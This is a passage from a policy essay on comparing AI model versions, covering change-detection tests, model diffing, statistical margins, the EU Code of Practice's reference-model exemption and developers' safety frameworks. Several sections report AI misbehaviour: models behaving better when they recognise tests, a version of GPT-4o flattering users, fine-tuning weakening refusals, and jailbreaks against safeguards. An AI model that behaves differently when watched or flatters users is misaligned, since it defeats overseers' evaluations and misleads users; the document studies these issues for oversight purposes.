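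They tried this on 290 altered copies of five small open models. The test gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 91 percent of the time, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. But every method had trouble detecting LoRA, a common low-cost kind of fine-tuning. Also, only 23 percent of the services they could reach on a large model marketplace reveal the probabilities the test needs.

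Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed the need for them in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Their method searches for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change to the model can change which one it produces. After one step of fine-tuning, the test ranked the changed model above the unchanged one 87 percent of the time. They also monitored 53 commercial services over 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider's public log confirmed that the provider had switched to an entirely different model.

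A test that uses a few short prompts to detect changes in a model cannot show that two versions are equivalent, because it reacts to harmless and harmful changes alike. It would be more useful for enforcement, since a regulator could check often and with little effort that the developer was still serving the version that was cleared. A clean result would not be conclusive, because the prompts might miss a change that affected only rare requests.

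### Comparing the models' internal features

Every method described so far depends on someone choosing the right prompts. Model diffing compares the internal activity of two models to find features that only one of them has, so it can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for. Wang and colleagues found GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature this way.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the technique to models with different designs. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models at once. They reserved 5 percent of the dictionary for features found in only one model, and trained the crosscoder on 100 million matched pieces of internal activity. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature they had not known about that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Turning it down stopped the refusals,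 and turning it up made the model decline to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds.

Researchers who tested a crosscoder recommend using it to find leads that other tests must then check. Most of the features it marked as exclusive to one model reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour, and some findings appeared in one training run of the crosscoder but not in another. It could also struggle to compare a model with its own fine-tuned copy, the comparison a regulator would most often need. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) likewise reports that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough for subtle fine-tuning changes, and proposes a version designed to detect them.

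Model diffing has no equivalence margin and no known error rate, so finding no differences does little to show that two versions are equivalent. But finding a worrying feature would be a good reason to refuse clearance until the developer had tested it. An outside reviewer would need access to both sets of weights to run the comparison.

### Certified bounds on updates

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead limit an update before the developer makes it, by computing safe regions around the model's weights. To certify a region, they calculate the worst result that any weights inside it could produce, which takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model once.

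The calculation overestimates the possible harm, and the overestimate grows with each layer of the network. In a deep model, the early layers may have almost no room to change. In their language experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore certified only the final layer, which sorted text using the fixed outputs of larger models. The accuracy guarantees for that layer were useful, but a frontier developer changes far more than one layer.

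Certifying from a finite sample of test cases also requires a safety gap. For an error measure between 0 and 1, the worst-case error on the sample must be below the limit *δ* by at least

√(ln(1/*q*) ÷ 2*N*)

where *N* is the number of cases and *q* is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. With *q* at 5 percent, about 15,000 cases bring the gap down to one percentage point. Reducing it to one in 10,000 would take about 150 million. The formula is conservative for rare events, and sharper ones exist.

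### What can spoil a comparison

A test cannot distinguish two versions if it is saturated, meaning that both score close to 100 percent or close to zero. Their scores will then fall within even a narrow margin. Xu and Wu screened eleven benchmarks before choosing three. On several of the best known, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, none of the three models had a success rate between 10 and 90 percent on more than 27 percent of the sampled questions. Dangerous-capability tests have the same problem. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the published account of the model's testing, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

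**Weak elicitation.** The same card shows how much a result can depend on the software around the model. When asked to speed up computer code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold improvement with Anthropic's standard set-up and a 427-fold improvement with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 300-fold improvement with about 40 hours of expert work, so only the second result exceeded that level. Evaluators who used only the standard set-up could have underestimated how much the new version differed from its predecessor.

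Test conditions can also change between versions. In Anthropic's virology trial, people working with Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on average, while those who had worked with the earlier Opus 4.5 scored 0.61. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, so the lower score doesn't show that the new model was less helpful.

Contamination occurs when test questions leak into a new version's training data, which can raise its score without improving its behaviour. A developer might also train on the refusal prompts a regulator planned to use. Running both versions on newly written, unpublished prompts would reduce the problem. Little of the recent research on comparing versions measures how large the problem is, and Xu and Wu used public questions.

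A fair comparison of two versions would mark both versions' answers again with the same grader and rules. Developers often use another model as the grader, and updating that model can change the results. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied five version updates to models that grade essays. None passed an equivalence test, and in four the grader's measured agreement clearly changed, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Fixed grading rules can also mislead. Singh raised one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 23 to 57 percent by changing only the software that extracted its final answers. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol lost 3.9 points on an instruction-following test under strict marking, but only 0.04 under marking that allowed small differences in format.

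**Correlated prompts.** The sample sizes above assume independent trials, but evaluators often write several variations on one scenario. If each scenario has *k* variations and their results have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective sample size is

*n* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

With ten variations of each prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the 4,100 trials provide only as much information as about 745 independent ones, and the developer would need more than 22,000 trials. Adding more variations hardly helps, because at that correlation even an unlimited number of variations of one prompt provides no more information than two independent prompts. Repeated runs have the same limit. Xu and Wu collected 45,000 answers from each model, but to only 900 questions, so their results are precise for those questions but less informative than answers to 45,000 different questions would be. Cacioli credits Miller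 (2024) with introducing standard errors that correct for such clusters to model evaluation.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a new version can seem safer than the old one when it is not, and more data cannot fix this. For example, the old version might give harmful answers 5 percent of the time in real use but only 1 percent of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 percent of tests, evaluators will measure a harmful-response rate of 4.2 percent. If the new version's real rate is 8 percent, but it recognises 80 percent of tests and still gives harmful answers in only 1 percent of those, evaluators will measure 2.4 percent and conclude that it is safer.

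Recent models differ in how often they notice that they are being tested. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends. It also said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model recognising tests better, but these two results aren't enough to tell how much.

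Models may also notice that they are being tested without saying so. According to *Overview*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of the transcripts from a behavioural audit. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness. The model then misbehaved more, especially by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Evaluators could run both versions with and without suppression and compare the four results. However, they would have to assume that the suppression worked equally well on both versions and did not itself cause the misbehaviour.

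### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Developers can already show that two versions are equally capable on benchmarks that a computer can score and where models don't already score near the maximum. The statistical test should be one-sided, since the concern is a rise in dangerous ability. It requires roughly 1,000 to 9,000 paired questions for margins of one or two points, which a developer can run quickly. Lightweight benchmarks like those the EU's Code of Practice accepts for its own comparison could supply part of this evidence.

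Many real upgrades would rightly fail an equivalence test. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a test of unusual biological knowledge, up from 0.524 for Opus 4.5, an increase that would exceed a five-point limit. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports cyber performance that matched or exceeded Mythos 5's, so even a minor release can raise a dangerous capability.

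Human uplift studies are much harder to compare. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, ruling out a rise of 0.05 would take about 340 people for each version. A developer could reuse the reference group's results only if the conditions stayed the same, and they did not stay the same in Anthropic's virology trials.

A developer can show that two versions have similar propensities under test, provided the behaviour in question is fairly common. A few thousand short conversations are enough for a margin of one percentage point. Rare behaviour is expensive to test, especially in agents that work through long tasks. Running 210,000 trials of each of the two versions would cost $4,200 at one cent per short reply and $2.1 million at $5 per long task. The audit of Mythos Preview covered 2,300 sessions, and even if a behaviour had never appeared in them, the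 rule of three would only bound its rate at about 0.13 percent.

Nobody can yet show that two models that behave the same in tests will also behave the same in use, at least when the models can recognise tests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. It expected the same of Fable 5, which is the same underlying model. By the time it released the 5.1 versions, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from very low to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

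Safeguards are the easiest of the three to compare on known attacks. A developer can run several thousand stored jailbreaks against both versions and apply a non-inferiority test, which costs about as much as testing ordinary refusals. They are the hardest to compare on new attacks, because attackers do not choose prompts at random. After 3,000 failed attempts, an expert may find one that works every time, and the rule of three gives no assurance against this. The time skilled people take to break each version is a more relevant measure, but a developer can seldom hire enough of them for a precise comparison. If the safeguard is a separate filter, the developer can at least confirm that its files have not changed, but would still have to check that it recognises dangerous answers in the new model's style.

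## How does the EU Code of Practice compare a new model with a safe reference model?

A developer that has measured the difference between two versions still needs rules for which earlier version can be the reference, how close the results must be and who judges them. The EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter appeared in July 2025, has the closest existing counterpart to substantial equivalence. Appendix 2 of that chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, exempts developers from some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer must show that the new model poses no materially greater risk than a "safe reference model".

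The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, whether or not it signs the voluntary Code. (The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.) Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may comply by other methods. But ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the Code as the default way to demonstrate compliance, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that the Code informs the Commission's assessment of companies that use other methods. Appendix 2 could therefore influence how the Commission judges companies that have not signed the Code.

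The rule grew out of an attempt to avoid repeating work on models derived from other models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, welcomed that aim in *EU AI Act* (2025), its commentary on the third draft. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, included a section headed "Safely derived models" in an early template for company safety policies. The final text doesn't require the new model to derive from the reference model, so a developer could compare two models from separate pretraining runs.

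The rule makes most sense for families of models. Suppose a developer has fully assessed its largest model and then releases a smaller one with the same safeguards and lower scores in biology and hacking. Outside evaluators might still learn something about the smaller model's refusals, but they would have little reason to search again for dangerous knowledge, because the larger model had more of it.

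### Which models can serve as a reference

A model qualifies as a safe reference for one risk at a time, so it might be a reference for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The developer must have put it through the Code's full process of identifying, analysing and judging risks, and found the risks acceptable. The AI Office must also have received the Model Report, which sets out the assessment, but doesn't have to approve the report. Models on the market before the Code was published can qualify without these steps.

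The developer also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The Code assumes a developer has this visibility into its own models, and into any other model for which it has the weights and everything else needed for a full assessment. A company could rarely use a competitor's closed model as a reference, because it sees only the outputs. Device makers can, and often do, cite another company's product as a predicate.

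Even a fully assessed model cannot be used as a safe reference model if there are other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. A serious incident after release could provide such grounds.

### What the new model has to satisfy

The developer first identifies the new model's risks and compares how each model could lead to harm. The new model fails this test if the developer reasonably foresees a risk scenario that differs materially from the reference model's. For example, if the reference model could only answer questions and the new model can also order laboratory supplies, the scenarios for biological weapons would probably differ too much.

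The developer then runs lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The new model's scores must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Some margin is necessary because, if chance affected each benchmark independently, an equally able new model would score no higher than the reference on every one of ten benchmarks only about once in a thousand comparisons.

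The Code does not define "negligible", and developers could read the phrase in two ways. Suppose the reference model answers 240 of 400 hazardous biology questions correctly and the new model answers 260. The rise of five percentage points is not statistically significant, so a developer might describe it as within the margin of error. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 11.7, so the new model would fail a non-inferiority test at any margin below 11.7 points.

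The Code's wording on uncertainty supports the stricter reading. Developers must include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for problems such as measurement error and missing information about the reference model, so uncertainty should count against the new model. The benchmarks must also meet the Code's general standards for evaluations, and its glossary mentions large samples and statistical power as ways to show that a result is sound. The Code sets no minimum sample size or numerical margin.

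A developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if it does not materially raise the risk. This would apply to a model that had become slightly better at school mathematics. It is harder to apply to a rise in unusual biological knowledge like the one from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, because the Code doesn't specify how large a minor increase can be.

Besides meeting the benchmark requirement, the developer must know of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher. Whether it meets this condition depends heavily on what it has chosen to find out. The required benchmarks measure capabilities. In the experiments on fine-tuning and quantization, small changes could sharply weaken refusals while leaving other abilities almost intact. A version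 weakened in this way would pass the benchmarks, and its developer might not know about the problem without refusal tests, which Appendix 2 does not expressly require. A regulator could argue that the published research makes the damage foreseeable, so a developer that fine-tunes a model and skips those tests has not met the condition.

The list of differences also omits affordances, such as a new tool or longer thinking time. These changes would have to be identified through the comparison of risk scenarios or the catch-all for other reasonable grounds.

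### Which duties disappear

The exemptions mostly remove checks by outsiders. Developers normally have to have qualified independent evaluators test a model during the full assessment. After release, they must give such evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning where available, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Neither duty applies to any risk on which the new model is similarly safe or safer.

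Developers also have to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model is similarly safe or safer on every risk they have identified. They do not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or a summary of their general safety framework if all their models qualify. The Code does not specify that a model must qualify on every risk for the published summary to be waived, so a developer might argue that qualifying on a single risk is enough to skip it.

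The developer keeps most of its internal duties. It must identify risks, decide whether they are acceptable, maintain safeguards, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must protect the weights from theft, unless anyone can already download a more capable model. It must also send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the reference model is safe and why the new model is similar to it.

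The Code is less clear on whether the developer can cut back its own in-depth tests. No clause expressly waives them, but Appendix 2 mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that the developer can reduce some of the work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can copy, follows this broad reading and would allow lighter evaluations that confirm the new model stays within established bounds, less external evaluation and monitoring for the risks concerned, and simpler reports.

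In another respect, METR's wording is stricter than the Code's. It adds architecture and deployment to the differences a developer must consider, which would cover many of the new tools and settings that the Code's list omits. The developer also commits to watching for unexpected behaviour and to reconsidering the model's status if new information emerges. METR cautions that the template may not fully comply with the Code or represent METR's ideal policy. METR's November 2025 revision keeps a section on similarly safe models.

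### Appendix 2 beside 510(k)

| Element | 510(k) | Appendix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible comparator | A legally marketed device, including one cleared by comparison | A model that has completed the full process, or one released before the Code |
| Maker of the comparator | Any manufacturer | Usually the same developer |
| Purpose | Same intended use | No materially different risk scenario |
| Differences in design | Must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness | Must include none that the developer could expect to raise the risk materially |
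| Performance | At least as safe and effective | Capability scores no higher, apart from negligible or minor increases |
| Scope | The whole device | One systemic risk at a time |
| Decision | FDA, before the device goes on sale | The developer, which sends its reasons to the AI Office |
| Comparator later discredited | Existing clearances normally stand | Six months to find another reference or complete the assessment |

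The Code replaces intended use with risk scenarios, so a developer has to consider harmful uses and can't pass by describing both models as general assistants. Unlike device law, the Code also leaves benefits out of the comparison. A model that becomes much better at biology therefore fails Appendix 2, however useful it is, and needs the ordinary assessment, which it may well pass.

Because the Code treats each risk separately, a developer could apparently use one reference model for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons. This resembles the split predicates that FDA banned, and as with the ASR XL hip, the worry is that the combination might not have been tested. The benchmarks offer some protection, because the new model's general abilities must not exceed those of either reference by more than the permitted amount. They would offer less protection against a risky combination of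 tools and propensities.

The largest difference is who makes the decision. A device maker has to wait for the FDA's clearance, whereas a developer that relies on Appendix 2 chooses the reference model, the benchmarks and the margin, and decides whether the new model has passed. The developer normally gives the AI Office its reasons by the day of launch. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The interim report has to explain why the overall risk is acceptable, but the developer can leave the justification for using Appendix 2 to the full report. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office saw the comparison.

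The Code suggests one way to separate this decision from commercial pressure within the company. Executives who run research or products would manage the risks, while another executive with no such role would support and monitor the assessment. A developer that follows this arrangement is presumed to meet the Code's rules on responsibility, provided that the arrangement suits the level of risk. The second executive would be the natural person to challenge a claim that the new model is similar to the reference model, but still works for the company.

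### Can comparisons form a chain?

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A and then uses it to show that model B is similarly safe. If B could serve as the reference for C, and C for D, the Code would permit the kind of chain that led to predicate creep. Appendix 2 seems to rule this out, because a new reference must have completed the full assessment process. The rule for when a model loses its reference supports that reading. Developers must then complete the parts of the process they had skipped or reduced, so a model that relied on Appendix 2 has presumably not completed the full process.

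But the Code does not explicitly rule out using a similarly safe model as a reference. A developer could argue that B completed the process, since it went through identification, analysis and a decision on acceptability, and was exempt from external evaluation under the Code. The AI Office would also have received B's Model Report. However, the Code's terms are meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and a chain of models without external evaluators would serve that aim badly. The stricter reading, that a similarly safe model cannot become a reference, is more persuasive, but the AI Office could settle the question with one sentence of guidance.

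Under the looser reading, the permitted increases could add up from version to version. The stricter reading prevents this because B, C and D must each be compared with a fully assessed model, as in a fixed-reference comparison.

A developer can also reuse old results without Appendix 2. METR's November template quotes Commission guidelines that treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. When a developer reassesses a model, the Code lets it reuse any earlier parts of that model's assessment that are "still appropriate". A developer could therefore carry a biology result through several rounds of fine-tuning without claiming that any version was similarly safe, though it would have to judge each time whether the result still applied. Appendix 2 may also be available for such updates, since the Code's glossary defines "model" as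 a single version whenever the Code compares models.

### When a reference loses its status

A reference model can turn out to be less safe than its assessment suggested. Suppose models B and C rely on model A as their safe reference, and an incident then shows that A gives far more help with cyberattacks than its evaluators had found. Once A no longer counts as a safe reference model, the developer has six months to find another for B and C or to bring them under all the Code's ordinary requirements, including the parts of the assessment it had skipped.

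B and C can stay on the market in the meantime, unless their own risks appear unacceptable. In that case, the Code requires the developer to act, restricting or withdrawing them if necessary. This remedy goes further than 510(k), where recalling a predicate does not normally undo later clearances that relied on it. Under a similar FDA rule, the makers of the 12 meshes descended from recalled products might have had to check for the same flaw.

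However, six months is long enough for a developer that releases a new frontier model every month to retire B before the deadline and never finish its assessment. The developer could also switch to another reference from the same family, which might have the same undiscovered weakness as A. The Code does not specify who decides whether a reference has lost its status. It refers to a model that the developer had considered a safe reference, so the developer would probably decide first unless the AI Office intervened.

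### Use, criticism and enforcement

The public cannot easily count how often developers rely on Appendix 2, because developers put their justifications in Model Reports for the AI Office, and similarly safe status can remove the duty to publish a summary. Companies describe their general approach, but these descriptions do not show which releases the companies have treated as similarly safe. For example, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code.

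Some recent releases would have difficulty qualifying for the exemption. For example, Anthropic's 5.1 models might fail a comparison with Mythos 5 on cyberattack risk, given their cyber results, even if they passed on other risks. The exemption is likely to be most useful for smaller models in the same family and for updates that leave dangerous abilities unchanged.

In *GPAI Code of Practice*, Muller and Teilhard De Chardin welcome the requirement for external evaluations but warn of potential loopholes. Appendix 2 provides one of two exceptions to that requirement. The other applies when a developer searches early for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. Muller, who took part in the consultations on the safety chapter, and Teilhard De Chardin also object that developers decide for themselves which systemic risks are acceptable, and that the Code doesn't require approval of individual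 models before release. Both objections are stronger when a new model is judged by comparison with a reference model. If a developer was too lenient when it accepted the reference model's risks, the same leniency extends to every similarly safe model.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes the related complaint that developers decide what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. For Appendix 2, the developer could record its chosen benchmarks, the size of its margin and any increases it dismissed as minor. That would also help with a problem GovAI describes in biological risk assessments, where developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. A company can compare two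 of its own models consistently and still apply a much looser standard for "negligible" than its competitors.

The Commission has had the power to examine such claims since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. The office could use the same power to ask for the data behind a claim of similarity.

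Checking many such claims would strain its staff. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), whereas the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100. Getting access to a model can also be slow. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a delay of about three months, in which a developer might release several more versions.

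The AI Office has been working on standards for the outside evaluators whom Appendix 2 makes unnecessary when a new model is similarly safe. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which the Office presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Stricter standards should make full assessments more reliable, and therefore the reference models too. They could also make evaluators harder to find, which would give developers another reason to claim that a new model is similarly safe.

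Official guidance could limit such claims. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's rules on who manages risk within a company and turns them into a detailed checklist. A similar document on Appendix 2 could set a numerical limit for "negligible", require tests of refusals and propensities, and settle whether a similarly safe model can ever become a reference model.

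## How do developers decide how much to test a minor release?

A developer that uses the EU exemption has to explain its comparison to the AI Office. Otherwise, how much a developer tests a new version depends largely on its own safety framework, a public document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve developers have published one. Until February 2026, Anthropic's included an unusually precise rule for when a new version needed a full assessment.

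### Anthropic's "notably more capable" test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the company's framework, divided testing into two stages. In a preliminary assessment, staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model did better on automated tests in risk-relevant fields, by an amount equivalent to at least four times the effective compute.
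- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Effective compute measures an improvement in performance by how much extra training computation would have produced it. A better training method can therefore count as a fourfold increase even if the developer uses no more computing power. If a model met neither condition, the policy stated that "no further testing is necessary", but the executive responsible for the policy could still order a comprehensive assessment.

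This was a form of fixed-reference comparison. Suppose each update raises effective compute by half. The fourth update then has about five times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, so it triggers a new assessment, even though no single update was a fourfold increase over its predecessor. The six-month limit also caught improvements that the automated tests had missed. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 training compute for frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms raised effective compute a further 2.8-fold a year. At that pace a fourfold increase takes almost seven months, so each condition would have required a comprehensive assessment about twice a year.

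One condition concerned capability and the other the passage of time, so a version that kept its test scores but refused fewer dangerous requests would not have met either until six months had passed.

The interval was originally three months. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations left out basic ways of drawing out a model's best performance, such as giving it several attempts. It doubled the interval to six months in October 2024, explaining that the shorter one had made teams test often instead of thoroughly. This is a reasonable argument against very frequent full assessments, though Anthropic had a financial interest in making it because it paid for them.

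Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped both conditions. Under this version, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report, it must also publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

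Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic now compares a new model with all the models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or another document. If it analyses those risks in a system card for every release, each release joins the comparison set, and a series of modest improvements might never include a "significant" one. The regular Risk Reports limit how long this can continue, because they must cover every public model and present evaluations of each. But Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and justify the grouping, and the policy contains no test for "similar". This grouping is the closest the current policy comes to substantial equivalence.

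### Triggers at other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) commits the company to measuring the most serious capabilities "during each covered deployment". Covered deployments include new frontier models, significant changes in how people can use an existing model, and updates or distilled models whose capabilities have risen unexpectedly. OpenAI can only learn of an unexpected rise by testing, so it needs some tests that it runs on nearly every release. It plans to use "scalable evaluations" that can keep up with frequent releases, and "periodic deeper dives" to check that those evaluations still work.

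OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU requirements, keeps the quick tests before deployment. It treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer that accepted this would be cautious about reusing an old result to clear a new version.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a footnote, cited in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), under which a model distilled, fine-tuned or quantized from one below the "High" capability level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as the level that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Like any reuse of old capability results, this rule is sensible only if OpenAI's tests measured the best the parent model could do.

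Zhu also traced changes at three other large developers:

- **Google DeepMind.** In February 2025 its framework stated that a safety case, the documented argument that a model is safe, "will be updated through red-teaming". From September the wording was "may be updated if deemed necessary". The same revision removed a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate, from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The next version, in April 2026, strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened.
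- **Meta.** In March 2025 it replaced its framework without changing the version number. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the frontier. Version 2, of 7 April 2026, changed the response to a "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", provided strong evidence shows that the mitigations lower the risk to moderate or less.
- **xAI.** Until June 2026 its criterion for deployment was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a benchmark for lying. The version of 30 June replaced this with a general judgement that each risk is acceptable.

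Naver, a South Korean internet company, had aimed to evaluate its models quarterly, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. It replaced that rule in July 2026. Naver and at least one other developer gave up their numerical triggers for retesting within six months of each other. A general criterion can adapt to new kinds of model, but outsiders can't easily tell when a company has failed to apply it.

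### Changes that companies did not announce

Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve frameworks, and whatever each company had published about its changes, to measure how visible such revisions are. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of successive versions and classified 710 commitments as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added. A change was material if it affected a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence.

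For eight of the pairs, the company had published some account of the revision. xAI had published none for the other four. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes:

| How the company's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the commitment or its general class, but not what changed | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

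Anthropic's fourfold rule is in the middle row because the company announced the new schedule of Risk Reports but did not mention that it had removed the compute trigger. OpenAI's footnote on derived models is in the last row because none of the twelve items in its changelog covers it. thezvi also warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the changelog was incomplete.

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments. They failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings and 52 percent of the strengthenings. They did not mention 33 percent of the weakenings and 30 percent of the strengthenings at all. Companies therefore seem to describe weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, but to omit them only slightly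 more often.

Claude models did the first round of classification and the reliability checks, and Zhu, who wrote the rules, settled the disputes. No other person classified the changes independently. Two other Claude models agreed only moderately with the final verdicts on whether a company had announced a change. They scored about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. They agreed much more closely on whether commitments had become weaker. The counts also weight every change equally, so lengthening the interval between policy reviews counts as much as dropping a promise to pause training.

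Despite these limits, the study shows that a framework can drift as a model can. An auditor who checks a release only against the framework's current text accepts every earlier weakening. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision.

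### Four releases

The way companies have handled particular releases shows how much these rules leave to judgement.

| Release | What the developer tested again | What it carried over | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Not set out in a system card | Not set out in a system card | Not a frontier model |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Full set of dangerous capabilities | No earlier finding that weaker safeguards were enough | Could not rule out a weapons-related threshold |
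| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Automated capability tests, refusals and general behaviour | Opus 4's comprehensive assessment and level of safeguards | Not "notably more capable" than Opus 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Capabilities, with a new report on sabotage risk | A reporting commitment made with Opus 4.5 | Research threshold increasingly hard to rule out |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, telling the news site TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. The company later added that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3. This was an argument from equivalence, with o3 as the reference model, but OpenAI had not published the evidence for it at launch. The argument also concerned capability, whereas the most visible failure of an OpenAI update that month was one of propensity, when a version of GPT-4o flattered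 users.

Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. As in a non-inferiority test, uncertainty counted against the product, because Anthropic's policy at the time required it to act as if a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. OpenAI reports in its 2026 framework that it has made similar decisions.

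Opus 4.1 came out less than three months later and is the clearest case of clearance by comparison. Anthropic decided that the model met neither condition for a comprehensive assessment. The fourfold rule did not require any further tests, but Anthropic ran a shorter set anyway and kept the stricter safeguards. The tests covered refusals and behaviour, which small updates are most likely to disturb.

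The comparison for Opus 4.6 led to more work. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. It judged that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it wanted. It therefore published the sabotage report instead of depending on those assessments alone.

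Doubt about the evidence led to stronger safeguards for Opus 4 and an additional report for Opus 4.6. Both responses may have been right, since the thresholds and risks differed. But in each case, Anthropic decided whether the remaining doubt was large enough to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. If an outside reviewer had had the power to refuse clearance, Anthropic would have had to persuade that reviewer too.

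### Measuring risk against competitors' models

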